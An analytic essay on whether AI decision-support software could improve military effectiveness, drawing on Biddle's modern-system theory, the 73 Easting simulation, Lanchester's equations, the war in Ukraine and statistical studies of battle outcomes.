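# Where AI decision support could change military effectiveness and where it cannot

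## Military effectiveness, AI decision support and the path from advice to outcome

Military effectiveness is how much fighting power a force gets from its people, money and weapons. Two armies with the same tanks and the same number of soldiers can differ widely in effectiveness because one trains harder, scouts better or moves its reserves sooner. Historians and political scientists study the subject partly to explain why rich, well-armed forces sometimes fight badly. It has gained new practical interest because armed forces now use AI software to sort intelligence, forecast an enemy's moves and draft plans, and they hope it will lead to better and faster decisions.

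The definition of effectiveness used here follows *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations* (Millett, Murray and Watman, 1987), written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It describes effectiveness as the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power, and fighting power as the ability to destroy the enemy while limiting the damage the enemy can do in return. It counts morale and the intellectual quality of commanders as resources, along with manpower, money and industry. If only people, money and weapons count as resources, good judgment becomes part of the conversion process, where better advice could make a difference.

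Victory depends on numbers, the enemy and luck as well as on military effectiveness. The Soviet Union beat Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 and Germany in the war of 1941–45, yet Millett and colleagues judged that the Finns and the Germans ran their operations more effectively, with fewer resources. If an army with AI tools wins a war, the win alone does not show that the tools made it fight better.

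### The levels of war

Soldiers and scholars usually divide war into three levels. The American bombing of Germany in the Second World War includes an example of each.

- The strategic level concerns how a country uses its armed forces to reach the goals its political leaders have set. In 1941 the US Army Air Forces decided that air power could do most by attacking Germany itself, to destroy its ability and will to make war.
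- The operational level concerns campaigns, meaning the use of large forces across a theater of war to reach a strategic objective. The air forces chose massed daylight raids on industrial targets from high altitude.
- The tactical level concerns how units fight a single engagement. Heavy bombers flew without evasive turns, which made the bombing more accurate and gave the gunners a steadier platform.

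Millett and colleagues add a political level, at which armed forces compete at home for budgets, recruits and industrial support. They doubt that any military has ever been fully effective at every level, partly because the demands of different levels conflict. American units in Vietnam might have fought better tactically by closing with the enemy instead of relying so much on indirect fire, but the extra casualties would probably have reduced political support for the military. Advice that is good at one level can therefore be bad at another, so anyone who claims that AI improves military decisions has to say at which level.

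The Second World War gives some reason to think that a force can gain a large advantage by making better decisions with the same weapons. British and American forces had far better communications and motor transport than the Germans, but German commanders and staffs were quicker to regroup and redirect their troops. Millett and colleagues attribute this largely to mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. But the Germans still lost, and their edge lay in habits and organization, so it is not obvious how much of it a better adviser could have supplied. The size of any advantage from better decisions also depends heavily on the extent to which force employment (the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its weapons and troops) matters more than the weapons themselves.

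### What AI decision support does

AI decision support is software that uses AI to gather information, make forecasts, and propose or compare options for the commander or staff making a decision. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use mainly for intelligence and targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a July report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines such systems by six functions.

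| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a connected, current store of it | Sensor reports, imagery, supply records, weather, social media |
| Generate | Draws from that store the insights that suit one user's job | Showing a supply planner which units will run short first, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A duty officer sets up a screen for one assigned task |
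| Automate | Performs routine steps that follow a decision | Formatting and sending a fire order once a person has approved it |
| Share | Gives other authorized users the same picture | Filtering a report for an ally under the release rules |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passing orders to the Army's artillery control system without retyping |

Only the "generate" function produces advice in the ordinary sense. The others mostly get information to the people who need it or send out their orders, and much of the gain may come from these functions. One of the report's two case studies is ammunition supply for artillery. Planners now collect figures on stocks and expected needs by voice, email and chat, and units' written returns have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software could match those figures against the list of planned targets,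 keep a draft order up to date and work out delivery routes much as parcel companies do. The system Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe does not yet exist, so its benefits are estimates. They expect access to data to be a bigger obstacle than programming, because much of the data the software would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's other case study is the planning of air strikes. The US military takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's flying. In one step, planners assign aircraft and crews to hundreds of targets and time the flights. This is a scheduling problem that takes between 12 and 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut that to a few. They don't expect software to reliably choose the weapons for each target or plan the individual missions, which they think still takes experienced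 people. In both case studies, then, the main benefits would be speed and smaller staffs. Speed can improve the quality of a plan if the staff uses the saved hours to compare more options, but faster scheduling doesn't affect whether the campaign was a good idea.

### How it differs from an autonomous weapon

Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in who chooses the target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once active, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* compares such systems with semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected.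 Decision support gives a person a list, a forecast or a plan, and does not fire weapons itself.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system returns several courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a military task. Then intelligence arrives that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place, but their munition has a larger blast radius. The commander, with a military lawyer, has to weigh the chance of losing the target against the added danger to civilians.

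People make every choice in that story, but they choose from what the software shows them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape a decision before the human enters it, and they object that Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to targeting software once it can select and engage targets without an operator stepping in. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update the directive within 90 days. The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is clear enough on paper, but in practice it depends on how people behave. If a commander approves every recommendation unread, the software is choosing the targets, however the directive classifies it.

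### The path from advice to outcome

Advice affects a military outcome only if five conditions are met, and armies have failed at each of them. Someone must ask for the advice, it must rest on true information, it must be sound, the person in charge must accept it, and the force must carry it out.

By 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, understood why infantry attacks on the Western Front were failing and what might fix them, but it was the Germans who built on his ideas. In 1916 their commander Erich Ludendorff made the General Staff seek out the experience of men in the trenches, which it had not done before. Such knowledge can go unused in an army for years because nobody senior asks for it. Software may help a little by flagging problems nobody asked about, though it cannot make a leader want to hear about them.

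AI decision support also depends on the reports it works from. Millett and colleagues warn that without trust and honesty, reports on the enemy and on one's own troops become distorted or false as they move between levels of command. They cite the German Army after its victory over Poland in 1939 as an exception. Subordinate commanders could speak freely about their units' weaknesses, and the general staff used their reports to build a training program before attacking France. An AI system given careless or dishonest reports will base its answer on them, and that answer may look as confident as one based on accurate reports.

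AI developers work most directly on the soundness of advice. Another report from CSET describes limits to soundness that more computing power does not remove. Data on combat are scarce, deception and the placement of sensors skew what an army knows about its enemy, and nobody can eliminate all the uncertainty from a question such as "What will the enemy do?" Japan's leaders went to war with the United States partly on the assumption that Americans lacked the will to fight in the Pacific and in Europe at once, which they could not have checked against any physical law. Sound advice can also turn out badly. Millett and colleagues are not certain that the first great American raid on the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt was a mistake, given what its planners knew. They do call it inexcusable that the Eighth Air Force kept sending unescorted bombers into Germany until heavy casualties in a second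 Schweinfurt raid confirmed the danger.

Leaders also reject good advice. In October 1941 the German Army's supply officers warned that they could bring up either what the troops needed for the Russian winter or the fuel and ammunition for a drive on Moscow. The army's leaders chose to drive on Moscow, and Millett and colleagues call the winter catastrophe a direct result. When the adviser is a machine, people can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice when their own evidence should have led them to reject it, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list it among the risks of these systems. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. A headquarters that simply accepts more of the software's advice will accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

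An army can accept advice without following it. Early in 1918 the British knew a German offensive was coming. Their headquarters had drawn up an effective scheme of defense in depth, using captured German manuals and the experience of the previous year's fighting. General Gough's Fifth Army seems to have done almost nothing to carry out the scheme, and the army nearly collapsed in March.

Losses between advice and outcome multiply. Suppose the advice is always sound. Commanders ask for it in 80 percent of the cases where it would help, it passes along the chain intact in 70 percent of those, they accept it in 60 percent of the cases that remain, and their troops execute it in 50 percent of the cases where they accept it. The advice then takes effect in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168 of cases, or about 17 percent. If it were sound only half the time, the figure would be about 8 percent, so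 perfecting the advice would double its effect but could not raise it above 17 percent. Raising execution from 50 to 75 percent, with the advice still always sound, would bring the figure to about 25 percent.

The numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives the correct share if each percentage counts only the cases that passed the previous step. If each is a rate across all cases, the product is correct only when the steps are independent, and they may well not be, because a commander who asks for advice is probably more willing to accept it. With the same four rates, the true share could then be as high as 50 percent, if the same cases pass every step, or as low as zero, if the failures fall on different cases. The calculation also treats every case as equal, although one decision to start a war can matter more than a thousand about where to send shells. AI decision support also affects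 more than soundness. Ingesting and sharing data could raise the share of information that arrives intact, and automation gets orders out faster, though it doesn't help troops who lack the training to carry them out.

Medical researchers have measured a similar path from advice to action. In one standard model, doctors must be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations and found losses at all four steps, with a median adherence of 34 percent. The step with the largest loss depended on the type of advice. Doctors tended to adopt recommendations about drugs but then not keep to them, whereas they more often knew about recommendations on the general management of a condition but disagreed with them. These losses are hard to reduce.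 *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) reports that strategies to change doctors' behavior raise the proportion of patients who get the recommended care by between 6 and 16 percent. None of these figures carries over to armies. Generals can order their subordinates to follow advice, which should help with the later steps, but they also face an enemy who can feed them false reports and change plans on learning of theirs.

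## The theory that the way forces are used decides battles

The best-known argument that force employment matters more than weapons or numbers comes from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004). Earlier theories mostly credited victory to the bigger side or the side with better technology. Soldiers and historians also wrote about tactics, skill and leadership. But as the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains, builders of mathematical combat models usually left these out or held them constant because they thought nobody could measure them. Biddle wanted to analyze tactics as rigorously as the modelers analyzed weapons. His theory covers conventional land war, and he judges success by the ground a force takes or holds, the time it needs and the losses on each side.

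### Rising lethality and the modern system

By 1914 machine guns and quick-firing artillery had made it suicidal to move large groups of soldiers across open ground. Biddle argues that later weapons have mainly increased the distance at which exposed troops die. But a weapon can only kill what its crew can find and hit, so an army can survive by offering few targets. This fits the historian Trevor Dupuy's finding from battle records that armies spread out as weapons grew more lethal, and their average daily losses in battle fell, according to the Dupuy Institute.

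The modern system is Biddle's name for the methods that armies had worked out by 1918 for moving and fighting under such fire. Of its nine elements, the first six are tactical and the last three are operational.

| Element | In attack | In defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Move between folds in the ground and other things that stop bullets | Dig in below ground level |
| Concealment | Use smoke, darkness and woods | Camouflage positions and hold fire until the enemy is close |
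| Dispersion | Advance in small, separate groups, so that one shell hits few people | Scatter positions instead of manning one continuous line |
| Suppression | Fire at the defenders to keep their heads down while others move | Fire at the weapons that support the attack |
| Small-unit maneuver | Let squads pick their own routes around strongpoints | Let small groups counterattack without waiting for orders |
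| Combined arms | Use infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft to cover one another's weaknesses | Do the same, with mines and antitank weapons added |
| Depth | Keep fresh units behind the leading ones | Build positions for miles behind the front |
| Reserves | Hold troops back to pour through a gap | Hold troops back to close a gap |
| Differential concentration | Thin out quiet sectors to mass at one point | Shift troops toward the threatened point |

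These elements depend on one another. Troops who creep from cover to cover move slowly, so they need suppressing fire to move at all. Their officers cannot see all of them, so sergeants have to make decisions. Depth in defense slows attackers until reserves arrive.

If Biddle is right, two armies that both use the modern system should fight slow battles with heavy losses, whatever the decade or the weapons. Quick breakthroughs should happen mainly when the defender does not use the system. New weapons should widen the gap between armies that have mastered it and armies that have not, but make little difference between two armies that have both mastered it.

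Few armies manage all of it. Deep defenses are hard to control, and attacking them requires close cooperation between ground and air forces, which *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle, 2022) describes as at least as hard. There are political obstacles too. Owens notes in *Transformation* (2006), a review of the book, that an autocratic state may not want to give its junior officers the freedom of action they need, and coup-proofing (organizing an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler) also limits that freedom. Defending in depth also means letting the enemy take some ground at first, which is hard for a government to accept if its citizens live there.

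### Three battles

Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seem to suit rival explanations better than his own. The first was Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918. Trench warfare had favored defenders for more than three years, and the Germans had hardly any tanks. Yet they broke through and advanced about forty miles in just over two weeks. They fired a short, intense bombardment to stun the defenders, and small groups of infantry then slipped past the strongpoints. The British had too many men near the front and too few in reserve, and Gough's Fifth Army had barely begun to build its planned defense in depth.

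At Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British seemed to have every material advantage, with more tanks than the Germans and heavy bombers to open the attack. But the German defenses were deep, with antitank guns in the villages and reserves behind them, and the British tanks ran ahead of their infantry. In three days the British lost more than a third of their armor on the continent and did not break out.

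Predictions based on the technology of the time would have been wrong about both of these results. Biddle also ran statistical tests to estimate how often force employment matters more than numbers or weapons, because three chosen battles cannot show this.

He had already studied the third case, the 1991 Gulf War, in *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996). A coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 dead, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Most people credited American technology or Iraqi weakness. Biddle found that neither was enough on its own:

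- Air attacks did not remove the opposition. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived them, and at least 600 of those fought back, more than the Germans had in Normandy in July 1944.
- Better tanks did not save the coalition's troops by themselves. The US Marines mostly had 1960s tanks without the Army's new guns, armor and sights, and lost fewer of them than the Army did. In training battles in California, American units with the newest tanks nearly always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated the Iraqis' T-72s.
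- Greater skill had never produced such a result before. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against the Italians in 1941 had a comparable advantage in skill, but lost at least ten times as many soldiers in proportion.

Biddle concluded that skill and technology had multiplied each other's effects. Iraq's Republican Guard parked its tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which American shells passed through. The piles also gave away the tanks' positions, because they were the only landmarks in a flat desert. The Guard made almost no use of artillery, and its lookouts failed to warn the main force. Earlier attackers could not have exploited these mistakes so fully, because they lacked guns that killed at 3,000 meters and sights that worked in a sandstorm.

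### The simulation of 73 Easting

Biddle could vary these causes one at a time in a simulation of a real battle. On February 26, 1991, three American cavalry troops ran into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles, while their fire destroyed only one American vehicle. The Army and two defense research organizations then reconstructed the movements of every vehicle and infantry team, minute by minute, and built a computer simulation that could rerun the battle with changes.

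The runs Biddle reports vary two Iraqi errors (badly dug positions and no warning of the attack), two American advantages (thermal sights, which detect heat, and control of the air), and the skill of the American advance.

| Version of the battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi errors and both US advantages | 2 |
| Iraqis correct both errors | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
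| Iraqis get a warning but dig in badly | about 2 |
| Iraqis get a warning but dig in badly; no US thermal sights | 39 |
| Both Iraqi errors; no US thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi errors; no US thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi errors and both US advantages, but the US force arrives strung out | more than 25 |

With both errors corrected, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the American loss-exchange ratio (enemy losses divided by own losses) dropped from 43 to about 0.6. This happened because a tank dug in below ground stays out of sight until its own crew sees a target. In the sandstorm, the two sides therefore met at short range, where thermal sights gave the Americans little advantage.

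Correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis, so an adviser who noticed the poorly dug positions but missed the lookouts' failure to give warning would have made almost no difference. In a 1997 reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle explains that the simulation assumes troops of American quality except where someone programs an error into it. The simulated Iraqis therefore shot and maintained their tanks as well as Americans. The two corrections enabled a force that was already good at everything else to destroy nearly 50 American vehicles, which does not show that the same advice could have rescued the real Iraqi brigade.

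### Which elements advice could improve

Biddle groups the elements by level of war. For AI decision support, the level matters less than whether an army gets an element right by choosing well or by training its troops.

Differential concentration is the clearest case of a choice about how to use forces. In 2022 the Russians had too few troops to hold everything they had taken in Ukraine. They put their better units into deep positions at Kherson, left Kharkiv with thin defenses and weaker units, and kept attacking toward Bakhmut. In September the Ukrainians recaptured more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in less than two weeks, while their attack at Kherson made limited progress for over a month. A few senior people make such decisions, with hours or days to think. Good software could help them compare sectors, but only if its information about the enemy is right.

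Commanders must also choose when and where to commit reserves. This is difficult because a commander who sends them to the wrong place may have none left for the right one. A forecast of where the main attack will come could help a great deal, but the commander still needs a reserve whose troops can move at night and under air attack.

Depth depends partly on where headquarters chooses to put the second and third lines, and software could check that plan for gaps. It also depends on troops knowing how to fall back in good order and counterattack, which takes practice.

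AI could help with only part of combined arms and suppression, too. Planners decide which guns support which battalion and when the barrage lifts, and computers do this kind of scheduling well. At 73 Easting, however, the Iraqi artillery could not hit moving vehicles and failed even to concentrate its fire on fixed points as the Americans drove past. Better scheduling would not have helped gunners who lacked those skills.

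Any manual covers the basics of dispersion, cover and concealment, which are that soldiers should spread out, dig below the surface and hide the soil they dig up. An AI system could study overhead pictures of an army's own positions and identify the ones that are easy to spot. Some fixes take almost no effort, such as agreeing beforehand that silence from a lookout means an attack, so that the commander is warned even if the lookout is killed. But units also need practice, and Western ones start digging without an order because they have done it so many times. Soldiers who are scattered and out of their officers' sight also need a reason to keep fighting.

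Small-unit maneuver under fire depends almost entirely on training. A squad leader has seconds to react to things headquarters cannot see, and the squad has to respond at once. Software could improve the training, but a better plan from headquarters does not give troops this skill.

Advice can therefore help more with the operational elements than with the tactical ones, because few people make operational decisions and they have time to compare options. But troops without the tactical skills will probably gain little from a good operational decision, because they will die on the way to where they were supposed to concentrate.

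### What a choice can be worth

Equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War give a rough idea of how much a decision about concentration could matter. Suppose two forces shoot at each other. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Let a be the number of enemies that one soldier on side A puts out of action per hour, and b the same figure for side B. Then the losses per hour are:

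dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The first equation means that side A loses soldiers at a rate equal to the number of enemies times the effectiveness of each. The second does the same for side B. Dividing the first by the second removes time and gives aA dA = bB dB. Adding up the losses from the start, when the forces were A₀ and B₀, gives Lanchester's square law:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because each extra soldier adds fire and spreads the enemy's fire across one more target.

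If two forces of 1,000 with equally good weapons (a = b) each fight as a single body, they destroy each other and the battle is a draw. If side A instead catches side B split into two halves of 500 and fights them one after the other, the first fight leaves A² = 1,000² − 500² = 750,000, or about 866 soldiers. The second leaves A² = 750,000 − 500² = 500,000, or about 707. Side A has destroyed a force of equal size and lost about 293 soldiers.

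To have 707 soldiers left after fighting a united enemy, side A would need a(1,000,000 − 500,000) = b × 1,000,000, so a = 2b. In this example, a good decision helps side A as much as having weapons twice as effective as the enemy's.

Side A gets that result only if it attacks early enough, while the enemy is still divided. If the second half arrives when the first still has 250 soldiers left, side A has about 901 soldiers against 750, and it ends with 500 survivors instead of 707. It would also have had 500 survivors against a united enemy if its weapons had been only a third better. If the halves join before the fight starts, side A loses the advantage.

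Side A's troops must also fight as well as the enemy's. If they are half as effective, because of poor training or weapons, fighting the enemy one half at a time gets them only a draw. Side B must also lack equally good advice. An adviser on that side would warn against splitting the force, and if both commanders listened, the two sides would be back to 1,000 against 1,000. Advice that both sides have may still matter a lot, since whichever side ignores it could lose badly, but it would not give either an advantage.

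Lanchester's equations also leave out most of what Biddle describes. They assume that every soldier can see and shoot at the enemy, and that both sides fight to the last. These assumptions fit tanks on a flat desert better than infantry hiding in villages. Crowding troops together is an advantage in the equations, but the modern system exists because crowded troops in the open die. According to the Dupuy Institute, nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory. The example shows that a choice can be worth as much as a large technical lead, but not how often commanders get such a chance.

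### Objections to the theory

Biddle's account of the Gulf War drew three replies in 1997. Daryl Press thought that either the coalition's skill or its technology alone would have produced a lopsided victory. Press cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al Batin, where American tanks won at close range. Biddle answered that defenders often lose very few soldiers, so Burqan is weak evidence about attacks on prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s shot poorly, scoring between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, yet they still destroyed four of the best tanks in the world. Biddle's answer convincingly explains why losses were so low, but it does not settle Press's broader point that the coalition could have won easily in other ways.

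Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness," meaning roughly that American troops knew much better than the Iraqis where everyone was. If they are right, information can be a cause of victory in its own right, which would raise the likely value of AI decision support. Thomas Keaney stressed air power instead, and Biddle rejected both explanations. A passage published by the Dupuy Institute gives skill even more credit than Biddle does, naming better training as the main reason for the coalition's huge margin of superiority.

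The book was well received. In *Evolution or Revolution?*, part of a 2005 roundtable, Horowitz and Rosen called it a major contribution and complained that political scientists use power as a central concept but make little effort to understand its sources. Owens thought the most important objection was that Germany fought better than its enemies in both world wars and lost both. Operation Michael was a brilliant breakthrough, but Germany lost the war eight months later. Biddle's theory does not cover this, since he sets out to explain who can take and hold ground and accepts that the outcomes of wars also depend on other things.

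The theory is also hard to use for forecasting. Biddle acknowledges that people who forecast wars by judging tactics and leadership have a poor record. Most published forecasts of coalition casualties in the 1991 Gulf War were more than ten times too high. Counting an enemy's tanks is much easier than finding out beforehand whether their crews will dig in properly, and a computer that relies on the counts will lack the same information.

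### What the war in Ukraine has changed

Biddle sees the contrast between Kharkiv and Kherson as evidence for the theory. Both sides had drones and precision weapons in both places, yet the Kharkiv attack broke through while the Kherson attack advanced slowly. He also compared losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone. Ukrainian artillery inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle called this a continuation of an old trend. The figure of eight rests on Ukraine's own estimate of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 percent of them.

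Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed, although *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (Watling and colleagues, 2024) judges that its original concept was sound. Twelve brigades were to break through on a 30-kilometer front, cut off the town of Tokmak within seven days and then drive south. Speed was meant to keep Russia from using most of its forces, much as in Lanchester's example of the divided enemy. The attack bogged down among minefields and prepared defenses and never reached Tokmak. If the paper is right about the plan, better advice at the planning stage would not have fixed the main problem.

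Drones have since become a much stronger argument against Biddle. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Biddle's artillery figures are therefore out of date as a guide to what kills soldiers in this war. That alone does not refute his theory, since troops can hide and disperse against drones as they did against shells, and Zagorodnyuk describes a rise in dispersed small-unit tactics.

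The threat to concentration is harder to answer. Ukraine now has drones that strike reserves, supply hubs and headquarters between 30 and 300 kilometers behind the front. The Modern War Institute's *The Army and the New Paradigm of Ground Combat* asks how an army can breach a defense if it cannot mass, now that both sides can see and strike far beyond the front line. If troops die whenever they gather, a commander's choice of where to concentrate them matters less. Drones may therefore reduce the value of the decisions that AI advice could most easily improve.

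Some American officers and analysts think massing is still possible. In *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, Rivero (2026) applies Biddle's theory to argue that a force should combine jamming, deception, artillery and its own drones to blind the enemy at one place long enough to advance. An adviser that could predict where and when such a gap would open would be very useful. Andreasen, who lived in Kyiv and watched how Ukrainians used drones, is less confident. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan* (2026), he expects the US Army to struggle in this kind of fight. The war in Ukraine so far supports Biddle's claim that exposed troops die and that methods matter. It gives much less support to the idea that a well-handled army can still mass for a large breakthrough, since the clearest example, Kharkiv, dates from 2022, when there were far fewer drones.

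## Statistical studies of who wins battles and wars

Researchers compare hundreds of battles to learn what usually decides them. They begin with causes that are easy to count, such as troops and tanks, and calculate how much of the variation in results those causes account for. The usual measure is r², which runs from 0 (none of the variation) to 1 (all of it). The remaining variation is not necessarily due to judgment, so it can't be assumed to be the most that better advice could change.

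### The battle records

Much of this work relies on a database of 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973, which Trevor Dupuy's Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) completed for the US Army in 1984. It has almost 90 items on each battle. Some, like troop strength, are facts that good enough archives could settle, and others are opinions. For Gettysburg, HERO's historians rated the two sides even in leadership, training and morale, but gave the Confederates the edge in initiative and the Union the edge in intelligence. Helmbold and Khan (1986), in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, call such ratings "frankly judgmental."

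The database's facts are also unreliable. Helmbold and Khan logged about 400 omissions, ambiguities and errors. Biddle and Long report in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* that Army historians checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles and found 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army revised the database in 1986 and 1987, but nobody knows how many errors remain. HERO also never clearly explained how it chose the battles. Biddle calculates in *Military Power* that 85 percent of the battles since 1900 involve the United States, Germany or Israel.

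### Numbers, leadership and surprise

In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt analyzed battles fought from 1600 to 1973. They treated victory as economists treat a factory's output, as the product of several inputs, and estimated how each input changed an army's chance of winning. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, and that leadership, morale and surprise still mattered despite advances in weapons.

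Rotte and Schmidt took their figures on intangibles such as surprise and leadership from HERO's ratings. HERO's historians knew who had won, which may have influenced how they rated each side. If Rotte and Schmidt's findings on these factors hold, they are encouraging for builders of advisory software, because surprise depends partly on choosing where and when to attack, and leadership includes good judgment.

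Other researchers put less weight on troop numbers. Helmbold and Khan call the ratio of the two sides' troops an "unsatisfactory and inadequate predictor of victory," and the Dupuy Institute describes an equally poor fit in two sets of battles, one of them from the Second World War. The best predictors in Helmbold and Khan's analysis were based on casualties, such as a comparison of the fraction of its troops that each side lost. A commander cannot know those figures until the fighting is over, so they are of little use for predicting who will win.

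Biddle and Long also found no clear benefit from superior numbers. Their results differ from Rotte and Schmidt's partly because Rotte and Schmidt recorded who won, while Biddle and Long compared losses. A large army can win and still lose more soldiers than its opponent, as the Soviet Union did in the Winter War, when it suffered more than five casualties for each Finnish one. Rotte and Schmidt also included more than 200 battles from before 1900, which Biddle and Long left out.

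### Schooling, coups and culture

Biddle and Long studied why democracies win most of their wars. One existing explanation is that democracies start fewer wars that they will lose, because open debate gives elected leaders better advice about their chances and fear of the voters makes them listen to it. Another is that democracies fight better once a war has begun. Biddle and Long tested the second explanation against the possibility that democracies tend to have other useful traits.

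They removed duplicate entries from the database, corrected the errors they found in spot checks, and kept 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had complete enough data. For each battle they divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's. This is the attacker's loss-exchange ratio turned upside down, so a low figure means that the attacker did well. They then compared three sets of causes:

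| Causes counted | r² | Effect of a more democratic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, weapons and democracy | 0.04 | Attacker does better |
| The same, plus schooling, coups and culture | 0.42 | Attacker does worse |
| The same, plus schooling and coups but not culture | 0.08 | No clear effect |

Biddle and Long used each country's average years of schooling to measure human capital (the skills and health of the people an army recruits from), and recent coups to measure bad relations between soldiers and politicians. Governments that fear a coup often coup-proof their armies by rotating commanders, promoting officers for loyalty and stopping units from talking to each other. In the fullest comparison, attackers from better-schooled countries did better, and attackers with more recent coups than their opponents did worse. Democracy seemed to help only because it often goes together with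 such traits.

Most of the jump to 0.42 comes from culture, which is the weakest part of the result. Biddle and Long used each country's main religion as a rough stand-in for culture, and only two pairings matter much: the United States against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and Israel against its Arab enemies between 1948 and 1982. Something gave the Americans and the Israelis a large advantage over those opponents, but Biddle and Long concede that it may not be culture. It could be training, better commanders or better equipment, which the database would miss because it counts a tank from 1918 the same as one from 1973.

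Each country's schooling, coups and religion also stay the same for all the battles of a war, so the 223 battles provide far fewer than 223 independent comparisons between kinds of country.

### Wealth

Rich countries can buy more weapons, and they may also use them better. Michael Beckley's 2010 study of economic development used Biddle and Long's corrected loss figures, so the doubts about those battles apply to it too. Henderson and Bayer compared whole wars in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* and found that military capabilities had the largest effect on the chance of winning, followed by wealth and then democracy.

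A correlation between wealth and victory is hard to interpret, because an incompetent government can both ruin the economy and lose the war. In *Who Wins Wars?*, Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025) avoided this problem by studying changes in income that governments did not cause. When the world price of oil rises, an oil exporter gets richer regardless of how well its leaders govern. Libya won its first war with Chad while oil prices were surging and lost the second after they collapsed.

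Federle and colleagues applied the idea to 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. A windfall worth 10 percent of GDP, relative to the opponent, raised a country's chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the windfall money reached the armed forces. If money helps only through military spending, an extra 10 percent of GDP spent on the military would raise the chance by about 32 points. Most countries' entire defense budgets are smaller than 10 percent of GDP, so this figure is a large extrapolation from the data. Only 1.4 percent of the disputes were full wars, and many of the others involved no more than threats or the seizure of a ship.

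The study gives better evidence than the others that money causes success. It also shows a problem with treating whatever remains after subtracting the effect of wealth as the effect of judgment. If good government produces both wealth and sound military decisions, the subtraction also removes some of the effect of judgment.

### Force employment and information

HERO's historians recorded some aspects of how armies fought, such as whether the defenders held a fortified position. But Biddle and Long thought the standard datasets did not cover force employment, so they left it out and assumed that schooling, coups and the like were the deeper causes of how armies fight. In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Grauer and Horowitz tested the modern system more directly. They recorded how armies used their forces in decisive battles from 1917 onward and compared this with who won.

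Such a comparison is hard to interpret. If well-schooled countries with few coups are more likely to master the modern system, as Biddle and Long's assumption implies, then schooling and stability will predict victory partly because they predict how an army fights. Their estimated effects may therefore include some of the effect of force employment. Coding the modern system as a yes or no would also make it look less important than it is, because that coding leaves out how well a battalion dug in. Grauer and Horowitz chose battles that had proved decisive, which nobody could know until the war was over. Those battles may differ from the long, inconclusive fighting that makes up most wars.

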